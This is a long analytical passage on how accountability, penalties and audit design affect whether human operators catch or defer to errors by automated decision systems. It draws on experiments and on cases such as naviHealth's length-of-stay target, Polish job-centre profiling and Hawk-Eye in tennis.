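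Ordering people to check did much less. In another experiment in the same report, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. The experimenters told one group that they could verify the aid's directives and a second group that they must. They taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. With six wrong directives, the first group made an average of 3.84 commission errors, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group did significantly better than the others. Adding a second crew member or printing the word "Verify" beside each directive made no difference, and nothing the experimenters tried reduced omission errors. The students who were told they must verify had no reason to expect that anyone would ask whether they had.

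The results for professionals are less encouraging. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) described parallel studies of students and commercial pilots. The 25 pilots flew simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they had felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors.

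The lack of an effect is weak evidence that accountability fails with professionals. If the experimenters had split 25 pilots evenly between two groups, they would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it exceeded one standard deviation, which is very large for an instruction of this kind. Commercial pilots also already answer to an airline and a regulator, so expecting to explain themselves to a psychologist may have made little difference.

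The finding about pilots who felt accountable is a correlation, even though it comes from an experiment, because the experimenters could randomly assign the instructions but not the feeling. A conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check the instruments, without either causing the other. The pilots also reported the feeling after the flights, when those who had checked carefully had good reason to describe themselves as accountable. Their memories were unreliable, since they tended to recall expected warning signs that had never appeared. The researchers also made this comparison only after the experiment, which makes it more likely that the pattern arose by chance.

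The pilot study supports hiring officers who already hold themselves accountable at least as strongly as it supports telling officers that they are accountable.

### Unreliable aids and absent supervisors

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 undergraduates search for targets in a simulated combat identification task, which involves telling enemies from friends. An automated aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time, and the experimenters made some students accountable. Students with the 60% aid made more identification errors overall than those with the 80% aid, but this difference disappeared among accountable students. Accountability probably made them rely less on the poor aid and look for themselves.

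That is encouraging, but the study had only 52 students in four conditions, or about 13 in each, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The aids were also far worse than any a welfare office would knowingly buy. A student who checked the 60% aid would find a mistake in every two or three recommendations and so would often see that checking was worthwhile, while the benefits officer finds one in fifty. Accountability might help her more than it helped the students, because her work gives her so little encouragement to check, or it might help her less, because even an accountable person grows tired of finding nothing.

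According to Wilkins, the researcher in most earlier experiments was present and acted as an authority figure. People tend to comply with an authority in the room, but an officer's supervisor is seldom beside her. Wilkins therefore had 40 people play a computer simulation alongside an automated agent with no authority figure present. Half expected to be interviewed afterwards, and the others believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared with the agent and in both players' scores.

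Wilkins found no significant difference on the other eight measures. One of these, the thesis's own measure of accountability, was how prepared participants felt to justify their decisions. Expecting an interview therefore seems to have changed what people did but not how accountable they said they were, which is almost the reverse of the result for pilots. This suggests that an office would learn little from surveying officers about whether they feel accountable. Wilkins calls the results inconclusive, which is reasonable given 40 participants and eleven measures.

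### Answering for the process or the result

Process accountability means answering for how a decision was reached, and outcome accountability means answering for whether it was right. In a 1999 review of experiments on both, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability helps most when people know in advance that they will have to explain their decision but do not know what their audience wants to hear. An officer who knows her supervisor's opinion can repeat it, and one who learns only after making a decision that she must explain it will tend to defend it.

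In most laboratory studies, process accountability works better than outcome accountability. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, cite experiments in which it made people less inclined to keep putting money into failing investments, better at judging how confident to be, and more thorough in looking for information. One explanation is that people who answer only for results may become too anxious to think flexibly, whereas those who know that a sound method will protect them can concentrate on the method. Process accountability also tells people how to make a decision, which accountability for results alone does not.

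The advantage of process accountability depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgements from several cues. Process accountability consistently produced better judgements than outcome accountability when the task was fairly simple and people could weigh each cue separately. It lost that advantage on "configural" tasks, where the meaning of one cue depends on the others. The benefits officer does the simpler kind of task when she adds up a claimant's wages and compares them with a limit. Deciding whether two adults at one address form a single household is configural, because the meaning of a shared bank account depends on whether they are a couple or a mother and her adult son. Asking the officer to explain her steps would probably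 help more with the wage calculation than with the household decision.

Patil and colleagues also doubt how well the laboratory results carry over to organisations. Participants in process experiments usually don't know what their evaluator regards as a good method, so they think hard about every objection someone might raise. An employee generally does know, and can follow the approved procedure without thinking. If the office's guidance is to open the payslips, for example, she can open them and approve the file without reading them. The process experiments also usually promised participants a conversation about their reasoning, while some of the outcome experiments offered only a bonus, so Patil and colleagues think part of the benefit may have come from being treated as someone worth listening to.

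A much longer study favours outcome accountability. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy (outcome accountability) did better than those held accountable for their reasoning (process accountability), and the gap grew over time. Combining the two produced more accurate forecasts than process accountability alone and better knowledge sharing than outcome accountability alone. Forecasters eventually learn whether an event happened, so over ten months they can find out which habits work. The benefits officer rarely learns whether she was right unless the office audits her files or plants errors in them.

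At work, too, the effect of accountability depends on whom people answer to. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. When held accountable, they sometimes emphasised whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information. Similarly, an officer whose manager is worried about the backlog may focus on reducing it rather than on making accurate decisions.

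An office that followed this evidence might tell the benefits officer in advance that it will review ten of her 1,000 files each month, chosen at random from approvals as well as overrides. In the review meeting, a colleague from another team would ask her which evidence she relied on and what would have changed her mind, without revealing any view of the case. They would look at the correct answer together only after she had replied. At five minutes a file, the review would take 50 minutes of her time each month.

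The chance that at least one of the ten files contains a system error is only about 18%, so reviewers looking at outcomes would usually have nothing to discuss. Reviewers looking at process can use every file, because an officer who approved a correct recommendation without opening the payslips will struggle to explain why she thought it was correct. The office would still need seeded errors to find out whether she was catching more mistakes.

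### A bonus for accuracy

The experiment that found people less likely to correct an AI when doing so took extra work also tested a reward for accuracy. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker saw ten tables and decided whether the AI's figure for a given year and category was right. The researchers had written the AI's answers, so they knew where the mistakes were.

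The researchers randomly varied three conditions. The AI's first three answers were all correct or all wrong. Half the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one of the AI's answers. Half could win a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10%. They then compared performance on the other seven tables, four of which had wrong AI answers.

The bonus had no meaningful effect. Workers offered it rejected slightly more answers, including some correct ones, but were no more accurate. With about 1,400 people in each group, the experiment was large enough to detect a fairly small benefit. But the bonus was small. Only one in ten of the workers offered it could win, so it was worth an average of 7.5 pence each, or about 4% of the £1.95 that everyone received. Beck and colleagues suggest that it may have been too low or seemed out of reach. Workers also did not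 have to explain their decisions, so the result is evidence against small prizes rather than against accountability in general.

Beck and colleagues also suggest that the workers were already trying as hard as they could. The types of error the workers missed support this, because people who were clicking through without reading would have done about equally badly on every type. The workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the definitions. Just 21% of workers were right about a table in which the AI's answer was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

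The timings support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Workers spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not. After adjusting for other characteristics, Beck and colleagues found that slower workers caught more errors but also rejected more correct answers.

Workers who had to enter a correct figure missed more errors than workers who could reject an answer with a click, but they also changed fewer correct answers. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other group. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems mainly to have made them more reluctant to object, and it did not make them worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

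Workers' attitudes predicted their performance better than anything the researchers varied. Those who were sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors than those who liked it. Similarly, what pilots brought to the task mattered more than the experimenters' instructions. Both results are correlations, because the researchers did not control what people brought to the task. The version of *Bias in the Loop* in the *Harvard Data Science Review* concludes that organisations should consider who reviews an AI's output as well as how they review it.

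### Physicians and a failing AI

Experts, like online workers, can fail to notice that a system has stopped working. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI while the researchers reduced its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

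Neely's conclusion that the physicians did not reliably override the AI is fair, but they did not follow it blindly either. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so every correct answer was an override, and a physician who accepted all its advice would have scored zero. If there were only two possible answers, a physician who ignored the AI and guessed at random would have scored 50% on average.

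The trial also tested cognitive forcing, a popular remedy in which people must form their own opinion before seeing the AI's answer. It did not improve performance. In the last block, the group that used it scored 52%, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. A welfare office should therefore not assume that officers will catch more errors if they decide first, though officers who work from written documents may benefit more than physicians who listen to a heartbeat.

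The trial compared ways of presenting the AI's advice and did not vary accountability, so it cannot show what a warning or an interview would have achieved. But it points to a difficulty for both, because people who have not noticed that a system has deteriorated have no particular reason to check it more closely. The physicians knew they were in an experiment, and most still did not notice the deterioration. Neely expects credit officers and claims assessors who approve dozens of outputs a day to do no better, but this is a guess, since the trial covered one diagnostic skill, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and few real systems fail so abruptly.

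According to Neely, the trial's researchers favour monitoring by the organisation, which can see patterns across thousands of decisions. An office with 200 officers could notice in a day that overrides had doubled, even if each officer had seen only one or two odd recommendations.

### Failing to look and failing to see

These experiments disagree less than they seem to, because an operator can miss an error either by not examining the evidence or by examining it and not recognising what is wrong. Her chance of catching an error is roughly the chance that she examines the evidence multiplied by the chance that she then recognises the error. Accountability can make her more likely to examine the evidence, but it has little direct effect on whether she recognises the error, at least until she learns more.

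The table shows this with invented figures for two kinds of error. In both cases the benefits officer properly examines half of her files.

| Error | Chance of recognising it when she looks | Caught out of 20 now | Caught out of 20 if she examines every file |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payslips contradict the stated income | 90% | 9 | 18 |
| The system misapplies a rule on self-employed income | 30% | 3 | 6 |

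Perfect diligence doubles the number of errors she catches in both rows, but she still misses 14 of the 20 errors about self-employed income. If the office taught her the rule until she could recognise 90% of these errors, she would catch nine without any extra diligence and 18 with perfect diligence.

The instruments in the flight simulator were always accurate and easy to read, so any student who checked them would have seen the aid's mistake. To test why students still followed wrong directives, Skitka ran three further studies that described an aircraft, a car and a nuclear plant. Participants saw the computer's recommendation and the gauges' reading side by side, along with the reliability of each. They showed no general preference for the computer, which suggests that the students had erred mainly because they had not looked at the gauges. *Accountability and Automation Bias* adds that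 these commission errors also came partly from a belief that the aid had better judgement.

This is probably why accountability worked so well for those students and a bonus did so little for Beck's workers, who made many of their mistakes because they did not understand the rules. It also suggests an alternative to accountability. If the office showed the relevant payslip beside each proposal to stop a payment, the officer would see the evidence whether or not she expected an interview.

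Besides having an officer decide some files without the AI, the office can give her back a mix of files she got right and files she got wrong, and tell her that several contain errors. If she now finds the errors, she probably did not look carefully the first time. The mix must include files she got right because an officer who has been told there are errors may object to everything.

Holding officers accountable for how they read a file cannot help them catch errors that the file does not show, however carefully they read and however much they know. If an employer reported the wrong wage and printed the same figure on the payslip, the file will be consistent but lead to a wrong decision. Only checking outside the file, such as by calling the claimant, would reveal the error.

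### Feedback on reliance and whether the gains last

An officer may also rely too heavily on the system because she doesn't realise how often she does it. Feedback on her reliance would show her how many wrong recommendations she had accepted and how many correct ones she had rejected. The evidence on such feedback is more limited and more mixed than the evidence on accountability.

In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants control a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, they let some participants experience the aid's failures and only told the others that it could fail. Those who had experienced failures later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, although still not thoroughly enough, and the training did not clearly stop them from following a wrong one. Experiencing failures therefore seems to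 increase checking more than a warning does, which is a point in favour of seeded errors with immediate feedback.

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave some of their 249 participants a tutorial intended to correct their view of their own ability and show them that the AI could be wrong. People who had overestimated themselves had been relying on the AI too little, and the tutorial helped them rely on it more appropriately. It may have made matters worse for people who had underestimated themselves. An office that sends every officer the same message, such as "trust the system less", would help some and mislead others, because some officers object too readily and others too rarely.

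Neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether the gains persist. Wilkins notes that most experiments on accountability were also short, so nobody knows how long its effects last. The longer records of airport screeners and Tesla drivers are hard to interpret, because both groups may partly have learned how to satisfy the monitor. In the forecasting tournament, the advantage of outcome accountability grew over ten months, which is the best evidence that the effects of accountability don't always fade. But the forecasters remained accountable throughout, and they were not reviewing a machine's decisions.

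None of these studies withdrew the feedback and tested people again months later, but a welfare office could. It could hold random file reviews with half of its 200 officers for three months, then stop. During those three months and the next three, it would plant two errors a month for each officer, so each half would produce 600 results in each period. If officers normally caught about two-thirds of the errors, that would usually be enough to detect a difference of about eight percentage points between the halves, or a somewhat larger one if officers differed greatly in skill. If the difference appeared during the reviews and vanished afterwards, the office would know that it had to keep holding reviews.

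## Whether penalties make operators defer to the machine

Accountability can get the benefits officer to read a file, but she may still be unsure whether the system is wrong. Her decision then depends partly on which mistake is more likely to get her into trouble.

### How sure an operator has to be

Suppose the officer believes the recommendation is wrong with probability q. If she overrides it, she makes a mistake only if it was right, which has probability 1 − q. If a wrong override has a chance a of being noticed and the penalty is then A, her expected penalty for overriding is (1 − q)aA. If she approves it, she makes a mistake with probability q. If a wrong approval has a chance b of being noticed and the penalty is then B, her expected penalty for approving is qbB.

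An officer who cared only about penalties would override when (1 − q)aA is less than qbB, which is the same as

q > aA / (aA + bB).

Suppose the office punishes wrong overrides and wrong approvals equally, but notices 90% of the wrong overrides and only 10% of the wrong approvals. An officer trying to avoid punishment would then override the system only when more than 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%, sure that it is wrong. An officer who is 80% sure that the system is about to stop a family's payment wrongly is less likely to be punished for letting it happen than for overriding it.

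This imbalance can arise without anyone intending it. Overrides are rare and come with a written reason, so a supervisor can read them all, but a wrong approval is hard to find among nearly a thousand correct ones. Harsher penalties do not cause the problem by themselves, since doubling both A and B leaves the threshold unchanged.

When only 2% of recommendations are wrong, the officer needs strong evidence to become 90% sure that a particular one is wrong. Before she opens a file, the odds are 49 to 1 that the recommendation is right. To become 50% sure that it is wrong, she needs evidence 49 times as likely to appear when a recommendation is wrong as when it is right. To become 90% sure, she needs evidence 441 times as likely.

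The harm to claimants depends on how many files leave the operator in doubt. Suppose that in one month she is 95% sure that ten recommendations are wrong and 70% sure about another ten, and that her judgement is accurate on average. If she overrides whenever she is more than 50% sure, she overrides all 20. She corrects 16.5 of the month's 20 errors but reverses 3.5 correct decisions, so seven decisions end up wrong. If she must be more than 90% sure, she overrides only the first ten, and 11 decisions end up wrong even though she has read the files just as carefully. Over time she may also read less carefully, because a doubt is of little use to her if she won't act on it.

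The office can bring the threshold down to 50% by auditing approvals as often as overrides. It can do this by penalising only the mistakes found in a random 10% of all the officer's decisions, or about 98 approvals and two overrides a month. Auditing 90% of her approvals instead would mean redoing most of her work. Supervisors can still read the other overrides to look for faults in the system, provided the officer knows that those readings will not count against her. The office could also keep its uneven audits and make the penalty for a wrong approval nine times as severe. That would also bring the threshold down to 50%, but the one officer in ten whom it caught would be punished heavily for a mistake that her colleagues made without consequence.

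Equal auditing is not quite enough if an override takes extra work. Suppose each expected penalty, aA and bB, is as bad for her as losing 30 minutes, and writing a reason takes ten. She overrides only when 30(1 − q) + 10 is less than 30q, so she has to be 67% sure that the machine is wrong. Similarly, Beck's online workers became more reluctant to object when they had to type in a correct figure.

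A threshold of 50% minimizes the number of wrong decisions, but some mistakes do more damage than others. If wrongly refusing a payment is four times as harmful as wrongly granting one, the officer should override a proposed refusal once she thinks it has a 20% chance of being wrong. With equal auditing, the office would get this result by making B four times A.

Real officers do not calculate like this, so the formula predicts the direction of a penalty's effect better than its size. The formula also depends on what the officer believes about a and b, so one colleague's reprimand may affect her more than the office's published audit rates.

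### naviHealth and the 1% target

NaviHealth manages the care of Americans who have just left hospital. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares each patient with six million others in a database and predicts how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home. Case managers run the algorithm, collect the medical records and recommend either more care or an end to payment. A physician reviewer then makes the final decision. UnitedHealth bought the company in 2020. It is the largest insurer in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public health insurance for older Americans.

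Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated naviHealth in 2023 (their articles are on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page). According to internal documents they obtained, case managers in 2022 had to keep their patients' total days within 3% of the algorithm's prediction. In 2023 the target fell to less than 1%. Former employees said that case managers who missed the target risked discipline and possibly dismissal, whether or not Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

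One case manager who spoke to STAT had 27 patients, one of whom had a predicted stay of 17 days. If all 27 had the same prediction, their predicted stays would total 459 days, and the case manager's 1% allowance would be about four and a half days. A nursing-home association told a Senate inquiry about a patient who needed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond a predicted stay of 13.2 days. Paying for those 16 days would take more than three times the allowance, unless other patients left early.

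A target for agreement with the machine is more severe than a penalty for wrong overrides. In the formula, an operator who faces only the penalty can safely override the machine when she is certain it is wrong. Under a target, every extra day of care counts against her, including days the patient plainly needs. Even certainty does not make an override safe, so she will ask for more care only if she fears something worse from ending it too soon, or if her conscience outweighs her fear for her job.

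Case managers seem to have had little to fear from ending care too soon. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reports the plaintiffs' allegation in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, although roughly 90% of appealed denials were overturned. If an employer punished both mistakes equally but noticed 90% of wrong extensions and only 0.2% of wrong denials, staff trying to avoid punishment would have to be 99.8% sure that a machine's recommendation to end care was wrong before overriding it. The 0.2% is an allegation, and appeals are more common elsewhere. In 2023, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of prior authorisation denials across Medicare Advantage.

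Former employees described the behaviour that such penalties would be expected to produce. In 2021, managers asked whether staff who repeatedly requested longer stays needed retraining. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing her goals, including the length-of-stay target and paperwork deadlines. She and two other former case managers told STAT that staff did not always dare to request extensions, and that reviewers refused most of the requests they did make.

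UnitedHealth rejects the claim that naviHealth gives employees an incentive to use the tool to deny care. It told STAT that medical directors make those decisions under Medicare's criteria and that it considers many factors when assessing staff. A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1% target was based on company-wide data and did not apply to any individual patient.

The documents are good evidence that the target existed, but they do not show how much it changed decisions. People who left unhappily are more likely to talk to reporters, and no published figures compare how often case managers sought extensions before and after the target. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) cites a Senate report that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That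 was years before the 1% target, and the algorithm could have increased denials without any threat to staff.

Better evidence may come from the lawsuit. The estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who lost his coverage after about 19 days of rehabilitation, and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract and its duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide claims. Under the March order, it has to hand over records of how it has evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017. Those records could show whether people who asked for justified extensions were penalized for it.

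The case is three years old but still at an early stage. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of a class of patients, and expects the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027. In August, UnitedHealth tried to add a defence based on the rule that courts should not second-guess prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs replied in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier. No court has yet decided whether the algorithm replaced doctors’ judgement.

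### Corrections in Polish job centres

Polish job centres had no known target for how often clerks should agree with the computer's profile, yet clerks refused it in just under 1 in 100 cases. They feared repercussions if a supervisor later questioned a decision. The clerks gathered much of the data themselves in an interview with fixed answers. One question, about the main obstacle to finding work, had 22 possible answers, according to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin. The program scored each piece of data from 0 to 8 and added up the scores, according to GISWatch, a publication on digital rights.

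Accepting a wrong profile could do harm. About a third of unemployed people fell into the third profile, which gave them less chance of help, and AlgorithmWatch reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be in it. But the clerk who accepted a wrong profile ran little risk. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, found that profiling deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal. Some complained through administrative law instead, so some wrong approvals were noticed.

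The formula predicts few corrections when clerks are likely to have to explain a correction and unlikely to have to explain an approval. If even 5% of the profiles were wrong, clerks let at least four-fifths of the errors through. However, lack of time would produce the same result, and a single national figure cannot show whether clerks were rushed or afraid. The figure may also understate how often clerks disagreed with a profile. A clerk who thought a profile was wrong could perhaps have gone back and chosen a different answer in the interview, which would have changed the result without being counted as a refusal. An operator who fears having to justify an override has good reason to look for a workaround like this, and the developer then never learns that the system made a mistake.

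### Tennis umpires under Hawk-Eye

Tennis provides much better data on what people do when they expect correction, although there the machine checks the person. Hawk-Eye is a camera system that reconstructs where a ball landed. From 2006, players at many professional tournaments could challenge an official's call, and a large screen then showed the stadium whether the call was right. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (first circulated as *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*), Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared 109 men's matches from before these challenges with 589 from after. Hawk-Eye had recorded the ball's position in both periods, so they could identify wrong calls that nobody had challenged.

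A wrong "out" call caused officials more trouble than a wrong "in" call. When Hawk-Eye reversed a wrong "in" call during a rally, the reversal settled who had won the point. A wrong "out" call had already stopped play, so the chair umpire had to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players could dispute that decision as well.

Officials responded by calling more close balls "in". Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls up to 20 mm inside it, wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. Within a match, officials called later close balls "in" more often after a reversed "out" call and less often after a reversed "in" call. The response to reversed "out" calls was stronger.

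The likelihood of correction does not explain the shift towards "in". Within 100 mm of the line, players' challenges corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls and 22% of wrong "out" calls, which should have made officials more wary of calling balls in. If officials had previously minded both mistakes equally and changed only to avoid the consequences of a reversal, a reversed "out" call must have been at least 1.6 times as unpleasant as a reversed "in" call. An office that audits both kinds of mistake equally could therefore still have operators who favour one decision, if one mistake leads to a short note and the other to an argument with a manager.

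Correction did not make the officials careless. In the November 2026 version of the paper, their overall error rate on balls within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower under review, though the difference could be due to chance. They seem to have improved on slower shots during rallies, where errors fell by about 17%, but not on serves. On serves within 20 mm of the line, errors rose by about 23%. More care probably helps only when an official has time to use it, and on a fast serve the main thing an official can change is which way to guess.

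Tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. When Almog and colleagues compared only events observed both with and without review, the shift was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant. The adjustments within matches make their explanation more plausible, because the officials and conditions stayed the same. However, an umpire never sees the machine's answer before making the call, so the study supports the idea that unequal consequences move a threshold but does not show that people defer to advice.

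### Jurors and radiologists who disagree with an AI

A doctor who rejects an AI's advice may have to defend that choice in court. In an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in 2025, more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). They read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest. Depending on the version, the radiologist had worked without AI, used an AI that also missed the problem, or disagreed with an AI that found it.

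In the brain bleed case, the radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Just over 56% of jurors sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. Telling jurors about the AI's error rate helped the defence. When the AI had missed the bleed and jurors learned how often its all-clear results were wrong, only a third sided with the patient.

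The formula shows why this could affect a radiologist's decisions. If the AI reports a bleed and she wrongly rejects it, she risks a lawsuit in which jurors are unusually hostile. If she wrongly accepts it, the patient has an unnecessary scan, for which people seldom sue. A is large and B is close to zero, so she would have to be nearly certain before disagreeing. When the AI finds no bleed, A is close to zero and B is large, so even a slight suspicion makes overriding it the safer choice for her. Fear of being sued therefore pushes radiologists to report a bleed whatever the AI concludes, which is deference only when the AI reports one too. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says this causes patients anxiety, discomfort and higher costs.

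The radiologist can reduce the risk by reading the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a second experiment, in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had rejected an AI's correct warning of a bleed. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty when she had looked at the scan only once, after the warning, compared with 53% when she had also read it beforehand. The scan and her conclusion were the same in both cases. AJMC (2026), a journal of managed care, cautions that such experiments may not predict real verdicts. The procedure may also protect doctors more than patients, since physicians who formed their own view first did no better in the heart-sound trial that Neely summarised.

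Jurors do not always punish disagreement so heavily. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. German courts rely on doctors as expert witnesses, whereas American juries decide for themselves. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how reasonable a doctor's decision was in the case of a cancer patient whom chemotherapy had harmed. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice.

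| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Non-standard dose, AI agreed | Non-standard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

For each dose, every group rated the doctor higher when the AI had agreed. Four of those six differences were statistically significant. But most were less than half a point, and every average was above the midpoint of 4, so participants tended to see the doctor as fairly reasonable even when she gave a non-standard dose against the AI's advice. When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, doctors who accepted and rejected its advice got similar ratings, because a doctor who rejected it was following standard practice. The American results match those that Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer obtained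 from 2,000 adults several years earlier in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021).

For the benefits officer, the equivalent of standard practice is a clear rule of entitlement. If she can point to the rule, an investigator may forgive her for disagreeing with the system. She has much less protection if the case depends on her judgement about whether two people share a household, even though a system working from forms is most likely to need her input in such cases.

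Officials may also value a recommendation as protection from blame. Almog and colleagues cite research by Alex Albright in which lenient bail recommendations changed judges' decisions even though the information about risk stayed the same. One interpretation is that judges expect less blame for releasing someone if the algorithm recommended it. In the formula, this protection lowers B, the penalty for a wrong approval, and so raises the threshold for overriding.

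### Employers that count the use of AI

In 2025 and 2026, some employers began to assess staff partly on whether they used AI. Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told employees in April 2025 that the company would add questions about AI use to its performance reviews. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that the head of a Microsoft division had asked managers to consider AI use when assessing employees. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Accenture was tracking how often some senior staff logged in to its AI tools, and would consider regular use when deciding promotions.

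An employee whose firm counts log-ins can log in every day, reject all the AI's suggestions and still get full marks. If the firm instead counts accepted suggestions, or the share of work that AI produced, each rejection lowers her score even when the suggestion was bad. Such a measure works like naviHealth's target, though with a milder penalty. The officer in the earlier example had to be 67% sure before overriding the machine because an override took her ten extra minutes. If each approval also earned her credit that she valued as much as ten minutes of her time, she would have to be 83% sure.

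Counting log-ins could still discourage objections indirectly. An employee who knows that her manager wants enthusiasm for AI may worry that frequent objections will make her look obstructive, even if nobody counts them. The evidence for this is thin. Almog and colleagues cite two experiments by David Almog which found that visibility can instead make people rely on AI less. In one, people ignored an AI's recommendations because of how they would look to others, although no money depended on it. In the other, workers used AI less, and performed worse, when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it.

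Those workers perhaps expected the evaluator to think less of people who needed help. At a firm that promotes heavy users of AI, the same wish to look good would encourage workers to accept the AI's output. That would fit the earlier accountability experiments, in which people leaned towards whatever their audience wanted. To test this, an employer could plant the same errors in the AI output given to two randomly chosen groups, tell only one group that AI use will count in their reviews, and compare how many errors each group rejects.

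### Which penalties push in which direction

The formula gives a threshold for each way the welfare office might punish mistakes. The table assumes equal penalties for the two mistakes and leaves out the time it takes to write a reason.

| What the office punishes | How sure the officer must be to override | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of wrong overrides and 10% of wrong approvals | 90% | Deference |
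| Any override above a monthly maximum | No certainty is enough | Deference |
| The mistakes in the first row, plus every missed seeded error | 62% | Mild deference |
| Missed seeded errors, and no wrong overrides | Any doubt will do | Needless overrides |
| Too few overrides in a month | Depends on the quota | Needless overrides |
| Both mistakes, noticed equally often | 50% | Neither |
| Deciding without opening the evidence | Unaffected by the penalty | Neither |

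The 62% figure assumes that the office doubles the number of errors by planting 20 among the 20 real ones. If the office notices every planted error that an officer misses and 10% of the real ones she misses, it notices 55% of her wrong approvals overall, and the threshold is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.55). Planted errors can therefore undo much of the harm of questioning every override. The office still has to audit a random sample of overrides, because if it stopped checking them altogether, an officer could protect herself by rejecting anything that looks faintly suspicious.

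A minimum override rate can force even a perfect officer to make mistakes. If she is expected to override 3% of 1,000 recommendations and only 20 are wrong, she has to override ten correct ones to reach 30. A maximum can force her to accept the system's errors. If the system makes 40 errors in a month and she may override only 20 recommendations, she has to let half of the errors through. Even a target that isn't about the machine can produce deference, as Robodebt's planned caseload did by leaving no time for disagreement.

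Penalties for skipping a step give the officer no reason to side with the machine, though they are easy to evade. If she has to open the payslips before she decides, the penalty for skipping them is the same whether she approves or overrides. An interview about how she reached her decision is neutral only if the interviewer questions approvals as closely as overrides. Regulators' warnings that monitoring discourages open disagreement seem most relevant where only the people who disagree have to explain themselves.

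As a third choice, the office can let her refer a doubtful file to a colleague. Suppose again that she would spend up to 30 minutes to avoid the expected penalty for either mistake, and that a referral takes ten. She does best to refer the file when she thinks the chance of an error is between one-third and two-thirds, and to decide it herself otherwise. This sends the hardest files to a second reader, as long as the office does not count referrals against her and gives the colleague time to read the files.

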